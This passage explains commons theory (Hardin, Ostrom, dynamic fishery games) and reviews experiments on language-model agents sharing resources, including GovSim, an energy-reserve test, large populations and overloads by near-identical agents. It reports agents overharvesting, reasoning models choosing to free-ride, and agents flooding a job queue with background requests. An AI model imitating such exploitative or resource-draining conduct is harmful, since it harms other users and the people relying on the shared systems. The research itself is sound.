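In Levhari and Mirman's main version, the rivals never wipe out the fish, because a tiny stock regrows very fast. Amir and Nannerup also consider a stock that grows by a fixed percentage each season. If that percentage is 15 and the discount factor is 0.9, the planner leaves 90% of the fish and the stock grows by a net 3.5% a season. The rivals leave 82%, so the stock shrinks by about 6% a season towards zero.

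### What users know and what they can promise

The 18% also depends on what the two countries can observe. Amir and Nannerup compare three cases, with a surprising result:

- **Each country commits at the start to a complete schedule of catches.** The equilibrium is then exactly the planner's solution. Since the rival's catches are fixed, a country that overfishes bears the whole later loss itself, like the fifth agent facing four that always take 10.
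- **Each country sees the current stock and adjusts its catch.** This produces the 18% and is the worst of the three. When one country overfishes, the other responds to the smaller stock by catching less, and so absorbs part of the damage.
- **Each country also remembers who caught what.** It can then punish. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, worked out agreements of this kind for the same fishery. Both countries hold back until one takes too much, after which both return for good to the uncooperative catch. The threat can reduce overfishing, in some cases all the way to the planner's level, depending on the countries' patience and how the stock grows.

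A little information can therefore be worse than none. Amir and Nannerup suggest that a regulator could require users to submit binding harvest plans, chosen so that no user would gain by being the only one to break its plan. With ordinary quotas, a user whose rivals keep to theirs often does best by exceeding its own. The result requires that the stock grow predictably and that users affect one another only through the stock, so it would not hold if the two countries also competed on the price of fish. Someone would also still have to make the plans binding.

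### Hardin and Ostrom

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968), the best-known account of the problem, leaves out most of these distinctions. It describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal gets nearly all of its value (+1) but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing (−1), which all the herdsmen share. He therefore keeps adding animals, and so does everyone else. "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," Hardin concluded. He took the scenario from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd and used it mainly to argue for limits on human reproduction.

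Hardin doubted that appeals to conscience could help. People who respond to them by showing restraint lose ground to people who ignore them, so he expected such appeals to eliminate conscience in the long run. He preferred private property or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and parking meters. He also held that the morality of an act depends on the state of the system at the time. This holds in the five-agent pool, where taking 12 units would be harmless if there were only four agents.

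Critics disputed the claim that shared ownership leads to ruin. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop argued that economists had wrongly taken common property to mean unrestricted access, when institutions based on it had managed natural resources usefully since prehistory. Karpoff (2021) calls Hardin's essay influential but conceptually flawed. In his view, Hardin blamed free will in a finite world, whereas Gordon and other earlier economists had analysed the problem through property rights. Hardin's herdsmen face no limit on entry, make no agreements and punish nobody. If any of these conditions changes, ruin no longer follows automatically.

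The political scientist Elinor Ostrom supplied the evidence that real communities do change it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she compared shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, some of which had lasted for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, farmers could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. Ostrom found that the specific rules differed widely, but that the lasting cases had most of these features in common:

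- Users know who has the right to harvest and where the resource ends.
- The rules on harvesting suit local conditions, and a user's share of the benefits is in proportion to the work or money that they contribute.
- Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
- Monitors check the resource and the users, and they are either users themselves or accountable to them.
- Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence and with repetition.
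- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise themselves.
- In larger systems, local groups work within wider ones, with rules at each level.

Several of these features match the theory. A limit on who may harvest keeps *n* small and stops newcomers from competing away the surplus, as they do in Gordon's fishery. Monitoring lets users see who took what, and without that information the threats in Cave's agreements would not deter anyone. But Ostrom's penalties are much milder than Cave's permanent breakdown of cooperation. Milder penalties make sense where people make mistakes, because under Cave's rule one misjudged harvest would end the agreement for everyone.

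Ostrom compared existing cases and did not assign rules to communities at random, so it is hard to know how much each feature contributed. Many of her successes were also small, stable communities whose members expected their children to use the same resource, which gave them unusually good reasons to be patient. She also described failures, including Turkish coastal fisheries whose users never agreed on limits. *Draining the Energy Commons* reviews laboratory evidence that people over-harvest more when they are unsure how large the resource is, and also when they differ from one another.

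## What language-model agents do with a shared resource

The best-known experiment on language-model agents and common resources also uses a pool that holds 100 units, doubles after each harvest and can support five agents taking 10 each. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) described the experiment in *Cooperate or Collapse* and named it GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation. Other researchers have since rerun it with newer models, reworded it and changed its rules, so it is now possible to tell which of its results came from the weakness of early models.

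### GovSim

At the start of each month, five agents running on the same model privately request how much they want to harvest. The simulation carries out the requests simultaneously, and everyone then sees who took what. Next, the agents talk freely in ordinary language. The remaining stock then doubles, but if it falls below 5 units, it is permanently lost. A run lasts at most 12 months. Piatti and colleagues used the same rules in three scenarios, about fishers on a lake, shepherds on a pasture and factory owners who pollute a river. They tried to word the instructions to encourage neither greed nor cooperation.

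Of the 15 models tested, GPT-4o did best, but it sustained the resource for the full year in only 8 of 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 and GPT-4-turbo in 6. Most of the others used up the resource within two months. Each agent can harvest 120 units in a year if the group of five takes exactly the sustainable yield, but only 20 if the group empties the pool at once. GPT-4o's agents averaged 66 units.

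Overuse was 22% higher when the researchers removed the discussions for the four most successful models. In most conversations the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable amount, but they rarely enforced it. According to an automated classification of the messages, about 1% of what the agents wrote was punishing others or excusing their own behaviour. Every harvest was public, so the agents had the monitoring that Ostrom found in lasting commons, but almost none of the penalties.

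Their agreements were also fragile. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth joined, instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%, and the average harvest per agent fell from 66 to 35 units. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

Piatti and colleagues got better results by borrowing a moral test that goes back to Immanuel Kant, in which people judge an action by what would happen if everybody did the same. They added a statement to each agent's memory that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than the sustainable amount for that month, and they gave the number. Groups then lasted four months longer on average, and each agent's total harvest rose by 29 units. But the statement contains the answer to the hardest part of the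 problem, which is why *Theory of Scene* (2026) leaves it out of its own GovSim runs. The improvement shows that agents will use the right number when given it, but it is weaker evidence that a moral principle made them more cooperative.

GovSim reveals little about how interaction affects well-behaved agents, because its agents were unreliable even on their own. When the researchers asked each model how much to harvest, without any group interaction, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. The models that did worst on this question also tended to see their shared resource collapse soonest. Stronger models do better on most tests, though, so the correlation doesn't prove that the failures came from lacking this particular skill. Patient agents could have reached a better outcome without any concern for one another. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to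 an inability to work out the long-term effects of a harvest. On that reading, the fault lay in the individual models, and testing them alone was enough to reveal it.

### Replications and newer models

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) reran the lake version three times per model and got the same passes and failures. GPT-4o now lasted 12 months every time, but the lake is the easiest of the three stories. A newer model, DeepSeek-V3, also passed and took 99.5% of the largest possible harvest. Five copies of the smaller GPT-4o-mini each took 20 tons of fish in the first month, emptying the lake before any of them could speak. With the added statement about what would happen if everyone did the same, they lasted the whole year.

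Curvo and colleagues also mixed models, and small changes in the mix had large effects. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent sustained the fish stock in every run. With three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents, the stock survived in one run in three, and with two and three it was gone in the first month. Four GPT-4-turbo agents with one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted under four months on average, although GPT-4-turbo had never failed when grouped only with copies of itself. The weaker agents were responsive in conversation. In one exchange, an agent that had caught 20 tons agreed to take 10 from then on if the others did too. But the first harvest comes before the first conversation, and in several runs it had already done too much damage. Testing each model only with copies of itself would not have revealed these failures.

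By 2026, even some small models could reliably sustain a shared resource, which GPT-4o had managed about half the time. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses a variant of GovSim designed to study self-government. In its first game, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and two Qwen 3.5 models kept the resource from collapsing for 12 rounds in every run. GPT-5.4 Mini may have been too cautious, since it never took more than the sustainable amount but its efficiency was only 70%. Not all newer models succeeded, and Mistral Small 4 averaged only 6.8 rounds. Success in one game also didn't guarantee success in the next. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 10.4 rounds in the first game and 4.6 in the second.

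The distribution of power matters too. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents drew money from a shared pool that regrew, and whatever they left benefited them all equally. Agents with equal power kept the pool near capacity. Under rules that gave some agents more power than others, the pool collapsed earlier and more often. Ideal agents might also behave differently under unequal rules, so this effect could come from the incentives, the way models play a boss or a king, or both.

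### How much depends on the wording

Curvo and colleagues rewrote the lake story as one about a shared house, where the agents must remove rubbish before it becomes unlivable, and each removal leaves the agent that does it worse off. They describe the two versions as mathematically equivalent, but GPT-4o-mini, Llama-2-13B and two Llama-3 models, all of which had ruined the lake within two months, kept the house livable for 12 months in every run. In the house, agents discussed taking turns, an idea that never came up on the lake. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models had learned from their training text how people usually share chores.

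This complicates the explanation that weak models fail because they cannot foresee the effects of their actions. A model without that ability should have failed in the house as well. Some of the failures on the lake probably came from how the models responded to a story about fishing for income. In the house, a model can follow a sensible custom about housework instead of making a calculation it would get wrong.

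Wording that has nothing to do with the resource can also change the result. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added a passage to each GovSim agent's instructions about how the agents regarded, trusted or influenced one another. The harvest rules and the discussions stayed the same. Across four models and three kinds of relation, groups of three agents had clearly better sustainability scores with entirely positive relations than with entirely negative ones in 10 of the 12 comparisons. But compared with no passage, positive relations helped some models and harmed others. Telling the agents that their relations were neutral also gave different results from telling them nothing.

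A survival rate in GovSim therefore depends on both the model and the instructions it was given. The ranking of models may be more reliable than the percentages, since the reproducibility study found that the same models passed and failed. But that study kept the original wording for this check, so it did not test whether the ranking holds under different instructions.

### A shared energy reserve

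GovSim's agents can take as little as they like because none needs any particular amount. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, four copies of one model each manage electricity for a user that has surplus power by day and too little at night, so an agent that holds back can immediately leave its user short. The paper tests GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3.

Each agent has a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by day and needs 10 kWh at night, though it can do without 3 kWh of that by switching things off. It can keep its surplus in its own battery or add some to the shared reserve. At night it uses its battery and then requests power from the reserve. If the reserve cannot meet all the requests, each agent gets the same fraction of what it asked for and covers the rest with expensive power from the grid.

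The reserve holds up to 60 kWh, regrows logistically and starts half full, the level at which it regrows fastest. Running it very low reduces how much it can hold later. The researchers described all of this to each agent in general terms and gave it the goal of keeping its own supply going for as long as the run lasted, with little grid power and little switching off. They didn't tell the agents to preserve the reserve or to cooperate. The agents could not communicate or see one another's past withdrawals, and they didn't know the run would last 24 rounds.

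Together the four agents run short by 11 kWh a night. The researchers varied only how fast the reserve regrew, so that this demand came to 80%, 100%, 110% or 120% of peak renewal. They ran each model ten times at each setting. The table shows how far the reserve fell below its most productive level, averaged over the run. The last two columns give the researchers' calculation, described earlier, for ideal users who care only about their own supply and discount each later round by a factor *γ*.

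| Demand as a share of peak renewal | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Ideal users, *γ* = 0.95 | Ideal users, *γ* = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 110% | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% | 0% | 35.6% |
| 120% | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% | 0% | 58.2% |

When renewal could cover demand, the agents kept the reserve in good condition, so the instructions alone did not make them drain it. All three models overdrew the reserve once demand exceeded peak renewal. When demand was 120% of peak renewal, the reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7 on average, and it was almost empty by the end of 29 of the 30 runs.

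The agents could have saved the reserve with a small cut in demand. At 120%, demand exceeds peak renewal by 1.83 kWh a night. Leaving aside gradual wear, they could have closed this gap if each had switched off another 0.46 kWh, less than a sixth of its flexible demand. A single agent could have closed it alone and still had more than 1 kWh of flexible demand left.

The agents hurt themselves by continuing as before. They had to draw more than 93% of their grid power in the second half of the run. The harm was still small when the runs stopped, since grid power had covered only about 2% to 4% of the group's night-time demand over the 24 rounds. But by then the reserve was nearly empty, and an empty reserve regrows only if the agents put power into it.

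### Impatience or a tragedy of the commons?

The two right-hand columns of the table show that Hardin's explanation, that self-interest is enough to ruin a commons, does not fit well here. Self-interested users with a discount factor of 0.95 preserve the reserve, but the agents' results resemble those of ideal users with discount factors between about 0.90 and 0.92. A shortage 12 rounds away counts for 54% of its full weight at a discount factor of 0.95 and 28% at 0.90.

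The researchers asked each agent to keep its supply going throughout the run, so heavily discounting later rounds conflicts with the agent's own instructions. The harm is therefore more likely to have come from a hidden flaw in the individual agents than from a structural failure. By the checks set out earlier, the harm was avoidable, because a single planner could have preserved the reserve in all four conditions. Agents that pursued the same selfish goal more competently could also have avoided it, without new rules or concern for one another.

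However, the evidence for impatience is incomplete. The agents may have misunderstood how the reserve regrows, or failed to coordinate, and *Draining the Energy Commons* acknowledges that its experiment cannot separate these causes from poor planning. An agent that expects the other three to drain the reserve has less reason to spare it. The agents may also have been unsure how long the run would last, and an agent that sees a 10% chance of the run ending after each round has good reason to discount at 0.90.

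The resemblance to one range of discount factors also does not hold in an additional test, where the reserve regrew faster and demand was higher, again at 120% of peak renewal. Ideal users with a discount factor of 0.90 would have let the reserve fall 19% short on average, but the agents let it fall short by 63% to 72%. The agents may therefore habitually cover each night's demand without having any stable degree of impatience.

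The researchers didn't test a single agent with a smaller reserve to itself, which would be the simplest and most useful experiment to add. If the agent drained that reserve too, sharing would have little to do with the problem. If it preserved its own reserve but helped to drain the common one, its expectations about the other agents would be the more likely cause. The researchers also didn't let the agents talk to each other. GPT-5.4 Mini preserved the resource in the GovSim variant and drained the energy reserve, but the two settings differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

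### Hundreds of agents

Asking a model for a decision in every round becomes expensive when there are hundreds of agents. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a short program that plays without further help from the model. This approach also suits agents that act too fast for their users to approve each step, because a developer can read and test the program beforehand.

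The researchers asked for "collective" strategies using the words altruistic, benevolent, collective and prosocial, and for "selfish" ones using the words individualistic, opportunistic, self-interested and selfish. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies of each kind for each of three games, 9,216 in all. A game lasts 20 rounds, and each program receives the number of other players who cooperated in earlier rounds but not their identities.

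- **Public goods.** Each agent keeps one unit or contributes it. Contributions double and everyone gets an equal share. With four agents, the payoffs work exactly as in the safety-check example.
- **Collective risk.** Everyone receives 2 units if at least half the group contributes, and a contribution costs 1.
- **Common pool.** Each agent takes either a modest share of a stock or twice as much. The stock recovers fully if all are modest, and disappears for good if all take double when it is full.

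Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who choose a model and an attitude for their agents. After each set of games, each user compares results with another and tends to copy whoever did better. The table shows where the population settled after 2,000 such generations. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
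|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish users took over in all three games. One reason, according to Willis and colleagues, is that a group this large almost never consists entirely of collective users. Small groups sometimes do by chance, and their members then do well enough for others to copy them. If half the population is collective, about one in 16 groups of four will be entirely collective.

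An agent also gains more from selfishness in a larger group. In the public goods game, an agent that keeps its unit gains 0.5 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64, because the share it would get back from its own doubled contribution is smaller in the larger group. In the common pool, if all the other agents are modest in every round, an agent in a group of four that always takes double ends up with about 15% more than if it had been modest too, because the damage to the stock soon reduces what it can take. In a group of 64, it ends up with about 97% more.

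The public goods result is a structural failure, since selfish agents that reasoned perfectly would contribute nothing in any of the 20 rounds. The agents did what their users asked, and retraining them to pursue the same goals more skilfully would not help. Collective risk is closer to the stag hunt. No agent gains by changing its choice if exactly half the group contributes, or by contributing alone if nobody else does. Without communication, the agents have no good way to decide who should contribute. In groups of 64, their welfare score was close to the 24% they would have got if nobody had ever contributed.

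One result does point to a flaw in a particular model. When Willis and colleagues ran the common pool with 64 collective strategies and no selfish ones, Gemini's strategies reached a welfare score of only 50%, while Claude's and GPT's did well. In groups of four, Gemini's had done well in every mixture. The game and the requested attitude were the same for all three models, so the game's structure cannot explain the gap. A developer who tested only small groups would have rated Gemini the safest of the three.

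Prompt wording also mattered in the common pool. When asked to be "collective", all three models wrote strategies that behaved more like the selfish strategies than like the altruistic, benevolent and prosocial ones, though a user could reasonably expect the opposite.

The forecast of a selfish takeover depends on how the simulated users behave. They see one another's results, copy successful users, have no brand loyalty and can switch freely. Stronger copying generally left fewer collective users, though larger groups remained riskier at every strength the researchers tried. The agents also have only two actions and cannot talk, punish individuals or revise their programs. Willis and colleagues present their results as an indication of risks and differences between models, not as a prediction about real markets.

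### Does more reasoning make agents less cooperative?

In the public goods games in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), models that reason at length before answering contributed less than conventional models, the opposite of what we would expect if weak planning caused depletion. Agents chose between a group that could punish free-riders and one that could not, then decided how much to contribute. Conventional models such as Llama-3.3-70B kept contributing about 90% of what they could, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 series averaged about 40%. Some of these OpenAI models wrote in their reasoning that free-riding would maximise their own gain.

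That conclusion is correct when nobody can punish, so a capable selfish agent would also contribute little. The reasoning models' choice of group is harder to defend. Most of them stayed out of the group that allowed punishment, which conventional models overwhelmingly joined, and they met more free-riding and earned less. Staying out may still not be an individual error, because an agent might gain little by joining alone if the other agents are copies of it that stay out.

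Llama and the o-series differ in much more than reasoning, so the gap between them could have other causes. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning by prompting one model, GPT-4o, to think step by step or reflect on its answer during a public goods game. They also found that models with built-in reasoning consistently cooperated less than models without it across six games of cooperation and punishment.

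It is unclear whether the newest models still behave this way. Willis and colleagues used 2026 models in a public goods game, but they kept reasoning effort low throughout and compared collective and selfish attitudes instead. Collective strategies cooperated between 39% and 68% of the time, depending on the model, and selfish ones between 8% and 14%. So a current model's contribution depends heavily on what its user asks for.

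The energy experiment varied reasoning effort within each model at the highest level of scarcity. With high effort, Gemini's average shortfall dropped from 45.5% to 10.2%, while Grok's barely changed. GPT's rose from 39.4% to 46.3%, but chance could explain that difference. More reasoning did not reliably make these agents greedier.

The two kinds of experiment need not conflict, because their incentives differ. More careful reasoning could lead a selfish agent to preserve the energy reserve, since it will need the power later. In a public goods game without punishment, the same reasoning leads to free-riding. Better reasoning can therefore correct short-sightedness without fixing a failure built into the incentives. It can also make that failure worse, if earlier models cooperated only because they had not worked out that they could gain by stopping.

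## Overload when many similar agents make the same choice

A server or queue can fail within seconds if enough agents use it at once, even if it can easily handle the average load. That leaves much less time to react than the decline of a fishery, which takes several seasons. Copies of one model are especially likely to cause such overloads, because agents with the same training, instructions and information tend to make the same choice at the same moment.

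Suppose 30 agents each have one job to run, and ten servers can handle four jobs each. If the agents spread out evenly, three to a server, all 30 jobs run and ten places stay free. If every agent concludes that the same server is best, that server accepts four jobs and refuses 26, while the other nine stand idle. If the 26 refused agents all choose the same second-best server, four more get in. At this rate, the last jobs get a place on the eighth attempt.

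Testing one agent would not reveal the problem, because an agent on its own is right to choose the best server. The agents' interests hardly conflict, since there is room for all of them across the servers. Crowding onto one server isn't a Nash equilibrium, because any refused agent would gain by going elsewhere alone. But a copy that sees this reason to move will move together with all the other copies.

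The agents would do much better by choosing at random. Some servers would still get more than four agents, but on average about 27 of the 30 jobs would run. All 30 would run if the agents were numbered from 1 to 30 and followed a rule of choosing a server by the last digit of their number, because each server would then get exactly three agents.

Retries can make an overload worse. *HiveMind* (2026) describes agents that share a limited connection to a model and each resend their failed requests, which adds traffic just when the service is short of capacity. Engineers call this a "thundering herd". HiveMind's remedy is a central scheduler that decides when each agent retries and slows all of them down when responses start to take longer. This suits agents that share one account, but agents run by different companies have no common scheduler.

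### The El Farol problem

The economist Brian Arthur described the underlying problem in 1994, using the example of El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. In the version in *Shedding light on El Farol*, 100 people decide independently whether to go to a bar with 60 seats, and going is worthwhile only if the bar isn't too full. If they all expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is packed, while if they all expect a crowd, nobody goes.

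If everyone acts on the same prediction about which option will be crowded, the prediction turns out wrong, however much data or intelligence went into it. *The Minority Game* explains that a person can't choose a forecasting method sensibly without knowing which methods the others use.

Arthur gave each simulated person several rules for predicting attendance from past weeks. *Econophysics* (2009) reports that attendance then swung irregularly around the bar's limit. Different rules lead people to different forecasts, so they don't all go or all stay home. Random choices can have a similar effect. If each person had a 60% chance of going, attendance would usually fall within about five of 60, although the bar would still be too full on a little under half of nights.

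More sophisticated reasoning does not seem to solve the problem. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), language-model agents in this kind of setting coordinated no better than people or simple baseline rules.

Similar agents can also leave capacity unused. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents chose between a service that had recovered and a second service. Together, the two could complete eight jobs. Under one set of conditions, agents running on the model Haiku crowded into the recovered service and sent nothing to the other in 11 of 12 batches, completing about six jobs. Agents running on Luna used both and completed 7.5. Under the other exploratory conditions, nearly all the agents stayed with the second service and completed only about two jobs. The researchers identified this pattern after seeing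 the data, so it needs to be tested on new data.

### What Anthropic observed

In one of Anthropic's experiments of August 2026, an early version of a game-building project, 30 agents running on the same model came online together. Each could start a branch, a separate line of work on the code, under any name, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked another group of agents to each build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

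The clearest case of overload is the flooded job queue, which received 2.4 million requests for 117 accepted jobs. The agents had set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. At that rate, a single program would send 2.4 million requests in 22 hours.

However, the agents' similarity may not be the main cause of this overload. If asking more often improves a job's chances, every agent has a reason to ask more often, whatever model it runs on. The extra requests delay everyone else in the queue, which is an externality, as in the safety-check example. Identical agents probably escalate faster, but only a rerun with different models would show how much.

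Anthropic also ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting in any one round but all do better if all cooperate. The agents could communicate, and they settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their total reward. Similarity is again only part of the explanation, because agents that always choose alike could just as well have all cooperated.

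These are illustrations from single set-ups, and the request count comes from a single run. Anthropic does not compare its groups with groups of equally capable but more varied agents. It expects real-world agents to differ more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. But it also expects many agents facing the same situation to behave more alike than people would.

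### The symmetry trap

*Theory of Scene* studies the problem under more controlled conditions. Two agents running on the same model have ten steps to collect eight coloured balls. Two other settings use equivalent tasks. The agents act simultaneously and cannot communicate. In one version, an agent gets a ball only if the other doesn't choose it in the same step. In another, both must choose the same ball.

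With the model's random sampling switched off, the agents never completed the version in which they had to split up. Calling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help, because the labels didn't indicate which balls belonged to whom. After each collision, both agents revised their choice in the same way and collided again.

Randomness can reduce collisions but not eliminate them. Two agents that choose among eight balls with the same probabilities will pick the same one at least an eighth of the time. To finish in four steps, they must pick different balls when eight are left, then six, four and two. The chance of this is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%. Randomness also does harm when the agents need to choose the same ball.

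A more sophisticated agent predicts the other's choice and responds to it, but an agent predicting its own copy mostly repeats its own reasoning. The agents' predictions were correct only about 30% of the time when they had to choose different balls, compared with over 90% when they had to choose the same ball, a task agents already did well without making predictions.

The paper calls this double difficulty the "symmetry trap", in which whatever keeps the agents together also makes them collide, but separating them can stop them from meeting. In one test, reversing one agent's list of targets raised the success rate of agents without a special method from 41% to 95% on tasks that required splitting up, but lowered it from 97% to zero on tasks that required choosing the same target.

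The proposed remedy is a set of instructions, with no further training. Each agent first uses the shared scene to decide whether the task calls for splitting up, working together or taking turns. It then works out how the whole team should divide the work and takes the part that matches its own label. The table shows how often pairs of agents finished the task.

| Method | Must split up | Must choose the same target | Mixed |
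|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about the scene without special instructions | 41% | 97% | 57% |
| Predicting the other agent | 73% | 87% | 54% |
| Deriving a shared division of labour | 99% | 100% | 99% |

The remedy depends on the agents being distinguishable. When they had identical descriptions and random sampling was off, the remedy succeeded in under 1% of the tasks that required splitting up. Labelling the agents "A0" and "A1" raised this to 93%, and labelling them "Leader" and "Follower" raised it to 100%. Like the numbers in the server example, the labels help because the agents already share a rule for turning them into different actions.

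Using different models helps less reliably. Pairing the main model with one from another company raised the average success of agents that predict each other from 71% to 84%, but pairing it with a weaker model from the same family brought no improvement.

The remedy can still fail, because agents that follow the same reasoning can make the same mistake together. In long runs of GovSim, the shared-resource game, agents usually harvested the sustainable amount, but the stock collapsed when they divided up all of it in a single round instead of the half they could safely take. The collection tasks are also far simpler than most real work, and the study used fairly small models. Agents that meet as strangers on the internet may not know how many others there are, let alone have labels that everyone recognises.

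### Do different models make different mistakes?

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every farm grows the same crop. In the paper's model, firms hire from the same pool of candidates. An algorithm may judge candidates better than any one firm's recruiters, so each firm has reason to use it. But if all firms use it, they misjudge the same people, and together they can make worse hires than if they had relied on separate recruiters, even when the algorithm works as intended and nothing unusual happens.

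Buying from different developers would help if their models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made the same errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

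Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.3% (0.75 to the power of 20). Firms that judged applicants perfectly would all reject the same 75%, so not all of the difference is error.

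Researchers often express the overlap between errors as a correlation, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they coincide completely. If *n* models have an average error correlation of *ρ*, averaging their answers gives about as much information as averaging those of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied this formula to models that judge which of two answers is better. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) applied it to rough numerical estimates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured error correlations in forecasting, and the last row of the table applies the formula to its result.

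| Models and task | Average error correlation | Answers combined | Worth this many independent ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models as judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 10 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Small models making estimates (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*) | 0.59 | 30 | 1.7 |
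| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini making forecasts (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 3 | 1.2 |

The tasks differ too much to compare the rows closely. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In that range, three people would be equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5 independent forecasters.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether leading models make the same errors because some questions are hard for everyone. When they adjusted for difficulty, measured by how the open-weight models did, the correlation among leading models hardly changed on their main dataset. Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company. Errors overlapped much less between leading and open-weight models. But weaker judges also make more mistakes, and a mixed panel of 11 was right 91.5% of the time by majority vote, while the three leading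 models in the table reached 93.3%.

A majority vote can even be less accurate than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model gave the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong option.

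Correlations between pairs also don't show how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models each get two of four equally likely questions wrong. If their errors are on questions 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 1 and 4, all three fail on question 1. If the third model instead fails on questions 2 and 3, every pair still shares exactly one error, but all three never fail on the same question. Chen (2026) proves the general point in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and reports that all 67 models in a test failed on 5.2% of mathematics problems, when their pairwise correlations implied 2.1%. The 5.2% is based on only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

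Company names are a poor guide to whether models are independent, so Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the models' writing by checking how well a compression program could shrink two models' texts together. Among 38 models, a chance-corrected score for shared failure fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity in the meaning of the models' answers made almost no difference. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group more reliable.

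### Crawlers and volunteers' time

Shared systems on the web are already being overloaded, although most documented cases involve simpler software than the agents in these experiments. Willis and colleagues mention crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk, whose competition for AI training data took some small code-hosting sites offline. The traffic unintentionally had the same effect as a deliberate attack.

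Drew DeVault, founder of the code-hosting site SourceHut, described this from the operator's side in a March 2025 post, *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*. He wrote that fighting crawlers took 20% to 100% of his working time in any given week, and that the site had dozens of short outages a week. The requests came from tens of thousands of addresses, each sending so few that limiting individual visitors did not work.

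The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used for downloading images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the traffic that was most expensive to serve. Human readers tend to request the same popular pages, which Wikimedia can keep in data centres near those readers. Crawlers also collect pages that hardly anyone reads, which have to come from its main data centres.

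These crawlers are automated scripts, and the operators' accounts give no sign that a language model was choosing what to fetch. The cause is also closer to an externality than to identical reasoning, because a company that collects a whole site gets the data while whoever runs the site pays for the traffic. Similarity matters because many companies follow the same policy of collecting everything.

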